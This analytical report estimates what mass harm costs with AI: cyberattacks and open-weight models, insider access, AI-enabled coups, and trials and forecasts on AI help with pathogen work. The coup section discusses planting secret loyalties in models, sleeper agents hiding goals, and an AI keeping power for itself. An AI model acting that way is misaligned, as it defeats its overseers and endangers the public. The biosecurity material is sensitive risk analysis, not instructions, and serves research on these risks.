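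All three estimates are in compute, not dollars. Cheaper chips would make the price fall faster, while the cost of skilled staff might slow its fall. An attacker may not know the methods behind the savings, since companies keep many of them secret. The estimates also rely on test scores, which can improve faster than the ability to do a long and messy job.

The price of running models is also falling, and is easier to observe. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million tokens of output for GPT-4 in early 2023, and about a fifteenth as much for the comparable GPT-4.1 two years later. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra cost 61% less per solution than its predecessor.

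### Why an attacker may not need to train anything

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model needs only enough compute to run it, and perhaps a little more to modify it, because the developer has already done the training.

Leading open-weight models match closed ones within about a year. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on narrow tasks and just under seven months earlier on The Last Ones. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Zhang cites an older Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year for general capabilities.

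Even at the fastest of the three rates above, the cost of training a given capability takes 20 months to fall from $100 million to $1 million. An open-weight release can give an attacker a similar capability in four to seven months. For most attackers, what a few developers choose to release therefore matters more than the cost of training.

Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far through The Last Ones than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the cheapest attempt isn't the best value. But on narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

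The lag could widen again. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Using a lag of four to six months, the NCSC's Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can buy the same cheap AI labour. When AISI used several leading models to check its own computer systems, each found problems worth fixing, and AISI expects that larger token budgets would find more. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account, describes work on using such models to protect public services. Defenders also have advantages that an attacker can't easily buy. They can inspect their own code and settings, and companies can give them the best closed models months before similar open-weight ones appear.

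But defenders have to find nearly everything, while an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose that a network has 20 serious flaws, that the defender finds and fixes each with probability d, and that the attacker has an even chance of finding any flaw that remains. The attacker's chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − 0.5 × (1 − d))²⁰

If the defender fixes half the flaws, the attacker gets in 99.7% of the time. Fixing 90% lowers this only to 64%, while fixing 99% lowers it to about 10%. The numbers are invented and real flaws aren't independent, but the example shows why fixing most flaws may help far less than fixing nearly all of them. Compute can help with the last few flaws, as long as someone installs the fixes. Haigh wants organisations to install them within hours, and to take systems offline if they can't.

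Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The balance could be worse for defenders outside computing. A software fix can reach millions of machines in a day at almost no cost per copy, but Puri points out that AI might make a biological weapon much easier to design and release than a vaccine would be to produce and distribute, even for a government with far more compute than the attacker.

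## What does privileged access give that money cannot buy?

Almost anyone with enough money can rent compute, but other means of mass harm aren't for sale, because the government or company that controls them chooses who may use them. Privileged access takes four main forms, and outsiders would find some much harder to match than others.

| Kind of access | What it gives | What an outsider would need | Would money be enough? |
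|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to command | Use of an existing arsenal, army or police force | Trillions of dollars and decades, for an arsenal like America's | Not for a private buyer; perhaps for a large state |
| Entry to restricted materials | Dangerous material, equipment and trained colleagues | Unknown; Aum Shinrikyo's millions were too little, and the Soviet state probably spent billions | Only with experienced staff and years of work |
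| Model weights or research secrets | A finished AI model, or knowledge of how to build one | Tens of millions of dollars or more to train a rival model | Yes for a large company or state; others can wait for open weights |
| Use of a model without its public safeguards | Help that the public version refuses to give | The developer's trust, or a wait of some months for a similar open-weight model | Not immediately |

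### Authority to command

An outsider can seek authority legally, but money is an unreliable way to get it. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises another possibility, that someone outside government could build an automated army from scratch. That would take factories and raw materials as well as software, so it would still be expensive even if AI were cheap.

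Authority also gives an actor little power if nobody obeys. A writer in Lawfare argues that political neutrality requires American officers to disobey civilian leaders in some extraordinary circumstances. Kori Schake and Jason Smith strongly disagreed.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and sickened 17, according to the Justice Department. It closed the case in February 2010, having concluded that Bruce Ivins acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

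Investigators traced the anthrax to a particular flask and a batch of spores that Ivins had made and looked after, according to the official summary quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010). KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) reports that the task force spent more than 600,000 working hours on the case over seven years. That is equivalent to roughly 43 people working full time for those seven years.

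A committee of the US National Academies' National Research Council reviewed the FBI's science and found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The scientific link to Ivins's flask was weaker than the FBI had claimed, but this didn't clear him, because the FBI had also relied on ordinary detective work.

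If the FBI was right, Ivins didn't need to buy a laboratory, hire specialists or spend years learning the work, because the army had already paid for all of it. The attacks probably cost him very little, though nobody seems to have published an estimate. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and spent years on biological weapons, but there are no known victims from them. If the FBI identified the right flask but the wrong man, the attacker was still probably someone with access to restricted material. If it was wrong about the flask too, the case is much weaker evidence about insiders.

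The anthrax letters killed five people, far fewer than the 52 killed by the London bombers, who spent less than £8,000. But the five deaths may understate what an insider could do. The letters either named anthrax or told readers to take penicillin, which suggests that the attacker wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. Anthrax also very rarely passes from person to person, so the infection was unlikely to spread beyond those exposed to the spores.

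### Model weights and research secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished product. Research secrets are less immediately useful, but they stay useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. One of their examples is training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that learned of this method before it was published could have made every later model of its own more useful.

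Even at the slowest rate of progress estimated above, which cuts training costs threefold each year, two years' worth of stolen research secrets would let someone train a $100 million model for about $11 million. But the thief would still need chips, data and good engineers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run for one of its models used $5.6 million of computing, but analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. Research secrets are therefore worth most to states and large companies, while a small group would gain more from the weights.

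Secrets are also harder to guard than weights, because a company can keep weights on a few well-protected servers, while ideas exist in code, documents and people's heads. Participants in RAND's workshop said some of the most important secrets could leak in a casual conversation at a party. The study lists 44 ways secrets could leak, many of which don't involve hacking. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means staff learn only what their work requires.

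Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection to match RAND's five categories of attacker. The 20 experts they consulted largely agreed about the two lowest levels, which amount to ordinary good practice. At the highest level, staff might have to pass government-style vetting, work only in isolated buildings and perhaps live on site. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits of such measures would outweigh the drawbacks, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. Even a company that adopted all these measures could plausibly claim to stop most, but not all, top-priority operations by the most capable states.

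The cost of stealing a secret therefore depends on how well the company guards it. A lone amateur might be able to steal it from a careless company, while most states might fail to steal the same secret from a very careful one. An employee who already knows the secret wouldn't have to pay anything for it.

### Different versions of one model

Developers also choose who may use a model and which safeguards apply. If they release a model to the public, that version refuses dangerous requests. Selected organisations may get access earlier or with fewer limits. Government testers at AISI have used models with the cyber safeguards switched off, and a developer's own staff can use a model before any customer does.

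Access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is the clearest example of something money alone could not buy. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* recounts that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release. The company let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. An attacker could probably have afforded to run the model, but would first have had to gain Anthropic's trust.

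The advantage of privileged access may last only until a similar open-weight model appears. An outsider who can't buy access today may only need to wait some months, unless open-weight developers stop publishing models or fall further behind.

People inside an AI company always have its newest model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers could use internal systems to gain abilities usually associated with states, such as advanced intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states face. Governments might also come to depend on a company's systems for critical operations, which would give its leaders political power even if they never planned to seek it.

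### Could AI let a few people seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), summarising a report in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, all of whom already have privileged access.

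Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to fight, civil servants have to run the government and workers have to keep the economy going, and a ruler can fall if enough of them refuse. The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose or block it. But plotters have never needed everyone's cooperation, and Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

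They next assume that AI will surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking, and that AI systems and robots will be able to replace the people a ruler needs. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that machines can control a population that well. If ten people in a population of one million are real threats to a regime, a surveillance system that classifies 99% of people correctly will find nearly all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in 1,000 of the people flagged will be a real threat. The regime must then either investigate them all, which creates new enemies, or ignore the alarms, which makes the system useless.

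Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can solve this. The arithmetic doesn't support so strong a claim, because at 99.999% accuracy about half the alarms would be real. Their better argument is that such accuracy is unachievable, since people change their behaviour to avoid detection and officials falsify the data they send to their superiors. In 2022, for instance, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

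Yet a regime can survive without accurate predictions. Iran's AI-driven cameras didn't stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, but the government stayed in power through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. That violence required men who were willing to shoot, whom a ruler with enough armed robots might not need. This objection is therefore stronger against AI as a tool of surveillance than against AI as a replacement for soldiers.

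Replacing people with machines helps the plotters only if the machines obey them. A head of state might openly order military AI to put his commands first. The head of an AI project might build a secret loyalty into its models, which each generation would pass on to the next until the military adopted one. Researchers have made "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Those experiments show that a model can have a hidden goal, but not that the goal would survive several generations of training and testing in a model that then controlled an army.

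Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* points out that complex AI systems can behave unpredictably and that outsiders can hack them, which could make them harder to control than well-trained troops. A contributor to the online discussion of the coup report argued that plotters would have to trust their AI when few humans would help them control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself.

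Another contributor asked why developers should make a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, when they could train every version to refuse to help with a coup. One reply called this plausible and suggested making unrestricted models for particular tests and deleting them afterwards. This would remove one way to get a loyal AI workforce, unless the person in charge of training wanted one.

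The plotters would also need much better AI than their opponents. Several companies now compete at the frontier, and a lead of a few months might be too short to take control of a country. Davidson and colleagues reply that once AI can improve itself, the leading project could pull far ahead, and its chief executive could let only a handful of people use its best systems. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that Mythos has already reduced the number of people needed for targeted disruption. One commenter there suggests that countries with weak governments, concentrated digital infrastructure and poor control over their armed forces may be most at risk.

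*The Coup That Arrived Early* goes further and treats the report's threat models as a description of the present, which seems premature. Mythos showed that one company can hold a powerful model and decide who uses it, but not that AI can replace an army or stay loyal to a plotter. Disrupting a country's computers is also much easier than governing the country afterwards.

Finally, the plotters have to get past courts, legislators, rival officials and the public. Militaries will probably be cautious about weapons that need no human operators. Davidson and colleagues fear, however, that competition between countries will rush militaries into using them. They also acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they think safeguards adopted early could greatly reduce the risk, partly because most powerful people have reason to fear that someone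 else will take control.

Replacing soldiers and officials is the least advanced of these steps, because armies and governments still depend on people. An ordinary coup with some help from AI is easier to imagine, but many people could still refuse to cooperate.

### Seizing power is not destroying civilisation

Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly killed thousands of people and tortured tens of thousands, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Chile had roughly 10 million people at the time, so even 10,000 deaths would have been 0.1% of the population. The coup was a disaster for Chile, but organised society continued there.

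Most people who seize a country want to rule it, so they have a reason to keep its farms, power stations and tax offices working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentrated power alone is not enough to show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

A coup could still make civilisation-scale destruction more likely. It might start a civil war in a country with nuclear weapons, or lead rival states to attack before the new ruler became too strong. It could also give one person an arsenal and machines that carry out orders that officers might have refused. The new ruler would have the means to destroy a civilisation, but would still need a motive.

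Davidson and colleagues also fear that a successful coup in the country with the best AI could be the first step towards one person ruling the world. If that rule were permanent, many researchers would call it an existential catastrophe, but it would not destroy civilisation, because organised society would survive under a tyrant.

### Divided authority and outside audits

The simplest protection against a dangerous insider is to require a second person's agreement. If 100 people can each misuse a laboratory or a model alone, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. If any misuse needs two of them, and their intentions are independent, there are 4,950 possible pairs and the risk falls to about 1 in 2 million. The real benefit would be smaller, since people can persuade or deceive their colleagues, but it could still be very large.

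Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this kind of rule for the most sensitive research secrets. They also recommend compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that a replacement might notice anything odd. Davidson and colleagues want audits to check whether anyone has given a model a secret loyalty, monitoring of what AI systems do, and more openness about what they can do. An audit is most useful if the auditors can examine a model before the military or government adopts it, and if the person they are checking can't dismiss them. The auditors also need to understand the technology, which could become difficult if one project moved far ahead of everyone else.

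Dividing authority slows decisions. The delay matters to a president under nuclear attack, but hardly to laboratories or AI companies, where waiting a day for a second opinion is rarely dangerous. The two decision-makers also have to be independent. If an AI system takes over one of the two jobs and obeys the person who does the other, a single person has the authority again.

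## Does AI make a mass-casualty pathogen affordable to a small group?

Disease is the most plausible way for a small budget to cause enormous harm, because an infection that spreads by itself needs no further spending. In July 2024 Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, concluded that for less than $100,000 someone might now use AI to develop a virus able to kill millions of people, according to a column by Nicholas Kristof that the Deccan Herald carried. The wording is Kristof's summary, and it came without a calculation. If the estimate is right, tens of millions of people could afford the attempt.

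### Where the $100,000 comes from

Matheny was already using the $100,000 figure before chatbots could help anyone in a laboratory. In RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), an interview published months before ChatGPT's release, he said that this was the cost of making a new virus from scratch, while developing a vaccine cost more than $1 billion. Kristof also mentions a research team that, some years earlier, had made a virus in six months for $100,000.

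The figure therefore seems to reflect what trained scientists could already do without AI. By 2024 the price had hardly changed, but the claim had grown from a team of specialists making a virus to a small group with a chatbot developing one that kills millions. The price doesn't show whether AI can make up for the small group's lack of skill.

### What the price leaves out

The budget for one successful project leaves out the cost of failed ones. It may also leave out staff, equipment and a building, which a university team usually has before a project starts. An attacker would also have to hide the work, which slows it down. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, dismantled its own facilities because it feared a police raid. An attack can still fail after the virus has been made. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts the chance that an attack by a lone individual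 or tiny group "takes off" into an epidemic at about 20%, with a plausible range of 10 to 40%.

A rough calculation shows how much these omissions could matter. Suppose three specialists work for two years at $150,000 a year each. Their pay adds $900,000 to the original $100,000, so a project costs $1 million. Suppose also that one project in ten produces a working virus. If each working virus has Righetti's 20% chance of causing an epidemic, it would take 50 projects on average to cause one. That would cost $50 million, 500 times the original figure. The staffing figures and the one-in-ten success rate are invented.

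Even so, $50 million is less than Aum's chemical weapons cost, which was about $69 million in today's money. At the corrected price, rich individuals, sects and states could afford the weapon, rather than tens of millions of people. That is a big improvement, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The $50 million is also an average, and a single group's results could differ from it. A group with $1 million would most likely fail, and a group with $50 million that lacked a necessary skill might fail 50 times in a row.

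The response of health systems also affects how many people die. The time needed to develop and distribute a vaccine is probably a more serious problem than the cost. Matheny pointed out that a new vaccine or antiviral drug could cost billions of dollars, far more than the virus, but governments can afford that, and one vaccine can protect everybody. Isolation and protective equipment can save lives until a vaccine is available. Righetti estimates that an epidemic that takes off would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, with a central estimate of 2.5 million.

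### How much AI helps on paper

Much of the alarm about AI and biology comes from written tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A model that answers such questions well might help a beginner, but only if the beginner knows what to ask and how to use the answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 novices. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, worked on longer coding and design problems, and most did one problem under one of the two conditions. They had up to 13 hours for some problems.

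AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. On the virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%.

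The AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. On a long virology problem where both groups received the key scientific paper at the start, the AI group did no better than the other (53% against 58%). AI may therefore have been most useful for finding and digesting information, although refusals by some models and a mistake in the instructions make this result less reliable.

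### What happened in the laboratory

The largest test of practical work produced much less alarming results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus and involved a harmless one.

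Nobody told the participants how to do the tasks or which materials to use, and they could try as often as they liked. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to raising it 2.6-fold.

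AI looked more helpful on other measures. More people in the AI group succeeded at four of the five tasks, and on average they learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no benefit, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Still, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, so a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

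The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main measure. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Nine of the 153 beginners in the trial completed the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without any AI. These success rates do not measure a beginner's chance of building a weapon, because the trial provided a laboratory, materials and safety training for free and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one complete project. An attacker would also have to buy materials and set up a laboratory without attracting attention.

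### Why the two kinds of result diverge

Novices often can't tell when an AI model is wrong, so they may spend two weeks following a bad suggestion that an expert might have spotted and answered with a better question. Joe Torres, who helped to lead the trial, said in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In a laboratory, one such answer can spoil every later step, whereas in a written test it loses only one mark.

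Some of the difficulty is also physical. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a correct movement or a healthy sample looks like. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more confident that it would have helped.

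In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task to see how much of the failure came from a lack of manual skill and how much from bad advice. The task began with a design choice that needed no manual skill. The original analysis had recorded 56 of the 60 people who reached that point as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle.

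According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a workable design in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 had started with a workable design and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who got the design right may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that much of the failure came from bad advice, which a better model can fix.

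### Would newer models do better?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The older models also gave poor answers to vague or clumsy questions, which beginners tend to ask. Torres's trial used models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and added GPT-5 only for the last few weeks. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55 to 61% on the virology test, about as high as teams of leading virologists.

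However, Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed old data, and nobody seems to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan with either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two AI models also can't show how much either helps beyond what novices could do with the internet alone. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but those trials are at an early stage.

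Sceptics doubt that better answers from chatbots will be enough. The virologist Michael Imperiale told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. People can't learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed. Aum had money but couldn't buy this tacit knowledge, and the written tests don't show that a chatbot can pass it on.

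*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) responds that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so security experts shouldn't count on inexperience to stop an attacker. One result of the trial supports this view, since 55% of the people with only the internet kept cells alive, a task that was supposed to require a mentor. But few people in either group completed the harder tasks, which supports Imperiale.

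Both sides could be right about different attackers. A beginner working alone needs basic skill, good advice and the ability to recognise mistakes. AI may soon supply the advice and some of the ability to recognise mistakes. A small group that can recruit one experienced biologist already has most of the skill. AI might save that group months of work, but no published trial measures how much.

### What the developers have concluded

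In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than having shown that the models would help. OpenAI wrote that year that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

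*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from Anthropic's own tests. In a paper-based trial, Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores 2.53-fold, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 raised them 1.70-fold. A laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence that AI helped, though a trial that small could detect only a very large effect. The paper-based results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

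Anthropic worries about both beginners using known weapons and expert-backed teams developing novel ones, because the two groups face different obstacles. The science behind a known weapon already exists, while a novel one requires a new discovery. A model could therefore help a beginner cause harm without helping a team invent a worse disease, or the reverse.

Outside researchers have confirmed only part of this. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols, and Zhang and colleagues found that AI helps novices with written biology problems. Hong's trial did not confirm that models of that generation help novices finish the practical work. Anthropic's judgements about novel weapons are the hardest to check, because an outside test would need experts, a laboratory and a dangerous research question.

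Safeguards at a few companies also can't cover every model. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about practical biology, according to James Zhang. Rival open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks.

### What forecasters expect

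The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with excellent forecasting records, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI gained certain abilities. In a second survey, reported in Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 forecasters predicted the results of Hong's trial and estimated the risk of an epidemic. This survey also counted epidemics that caused $1 trillion in damage, and included accidents as well as attacks. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

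| Assumption | Median annual chance of such an epidemic |
|---|---|
| First survey: no assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| First survey: AI matches a top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| First survey: AI lets half of non-experts make a dangerous virus | 1.25% |
| First survey: the same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |
| Second survey: before the trial's results | 0.3% |
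| Second survey: after the trial's results | 0.2% |
| Second survey: a later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

Most of the experts thought AI would not match a top team on the virology test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, the non-profit that created the test, found that o3 had done so by April 2025. But o3 was also one of the models in Hong's trial, where AI gave no significant help with the core tasks. The experts therefore seem to have overestimated how much passing the test would raise the risk, and the annual risk may still be below 1.5%.

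The forecasters also overestimated the novices. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The virologists expected 30% and 40%, further from the actual results than anyone else, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, because they were made before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many people had followed bad advice.

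Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. In the second survey, a quarter of forecasters initially put the annual risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Righetti, who also worked on the trial, estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI taught both laboratory skills and attack planning well enough. His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. That figure assumes, among other things, that an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates become able to make a dangerous virus, and the published trials are nowhere near showing that.

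If the estimates for safeguards are right, prevention is very valuable because it would undo most of the added risk. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the UK has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The total is thousands of times the cost Matheny gives for a virus, but less than the cost he gives for a vaccine.

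### From an epidemic to a collapse

These forecasts concern epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, about one in 80,000 of the world's population. Matheny argued that a pathogen able to kill hundreds of millions would cost no more to make than one able to kill hundreds of thousands. That may well be true of the last step, producing the virus, because the cost of making a copy hardly depends on how deadly the virus is. But an attacker who copies a known virus has to accept its limits, including any immunity, vaccines and treatments that people already have. To go far beyond those limits, somebody would have to discover or design a worse one and learn how it behaves in people, with no safe way to test it.

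A civilisation-scale attack therefore falls on the "novel" side of Anthropic's distinction, where the likely attacker is an expert team. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used AI to design working viruses that infect only bacteria, so AI can already contribute to biological design when specialists do the remaining work. Righetti estimates that AI able to help discover new viruses, as well as teach laboratory and planning skills, would raise expected deaths from lone attackers from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. That is an average over many years without an attack and a few terrible ones, and the estimate ranges from 3,000 to nearly a million.

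Forecasts of the worst outcomes are older and even less settled. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median biological risk expert gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a 1% chance of causing human extinction. The forecasters with the best records gave 0.8% and 0.01%, so the two groups differed by a factor of nearly four on catastrophe and 100 on extinction. Neither group had to estimate how much money an attacker would need.

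## How do analysts turn a capability into a probability?

A laboratory trial or simulated attack can show that someone is able to do something harmful. To turn that into a probability, an analyst also needs to know how many people have the ability and how often one of them would use it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom approaches this problem with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes".

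A nuclear bomb needs material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that one could be made from a few common objects. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but a ban would have made people wonder why, and scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. Nobody could have collected all the objects either. In Bostrom's more optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance. In the worse one, society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

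Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, police can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global problems, and people have a very wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Organised society might survive that, as it survived the Black Death in Europe. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

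The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, he and a co-author write that some fraction of people would always choose any given destructive act, but that fraction can be very small. If one person in a million would do it, the world contains about 8,000 such people, and all of them could act if nuclear weapons were easy to make. If only 3,000 specialists could build the weapon, then at the same rate probably none of them would use it to destroy civilisation.

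### Sotos's model

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, put this reasoning into a formula. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, was partly trying to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, which may have destroyed themselves with biotechnology. Suppose that N actors are each able to end civilisation, and that each independently has a probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

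(1 − p)ᴺʸ

The median survival time is the value of y at which this chance falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives

y = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln 2 ÷ (Np)

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, 1,000 actors with a one-in-a-million chance each would give a median of about 690 years. Doubling either N or p halves it. (N here counts everyone with the ability, while in the formula for expected harm it counts attempts.)

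Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, applies the formula to an engineered plague, with p at one in a million.

| Who could do it | N | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of at least five papers on genetic techniques | 180,000 | 3.8 years |
| People and families with at least $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years |
| The same people and families, if one has a 15% yearly chance | 2,755 | 4.2 years |

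Sotos got the figure of 180,000 authors by searching PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The search found about 1.56 million authors' names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers.

The 2,755 "entities" are the world's billionaires, counted as people and families, whether or not they own a laboratory or have shown any interest in pathogens. The list leaves out companies and governments, many of which could also spend $1 billion. The $1 billion price has very little support. Sotos recalls a molecular geneticist who thought in 2014 that this sum would enable someone with his training to kill 95% of humanity, but Sotos gives no calculation.

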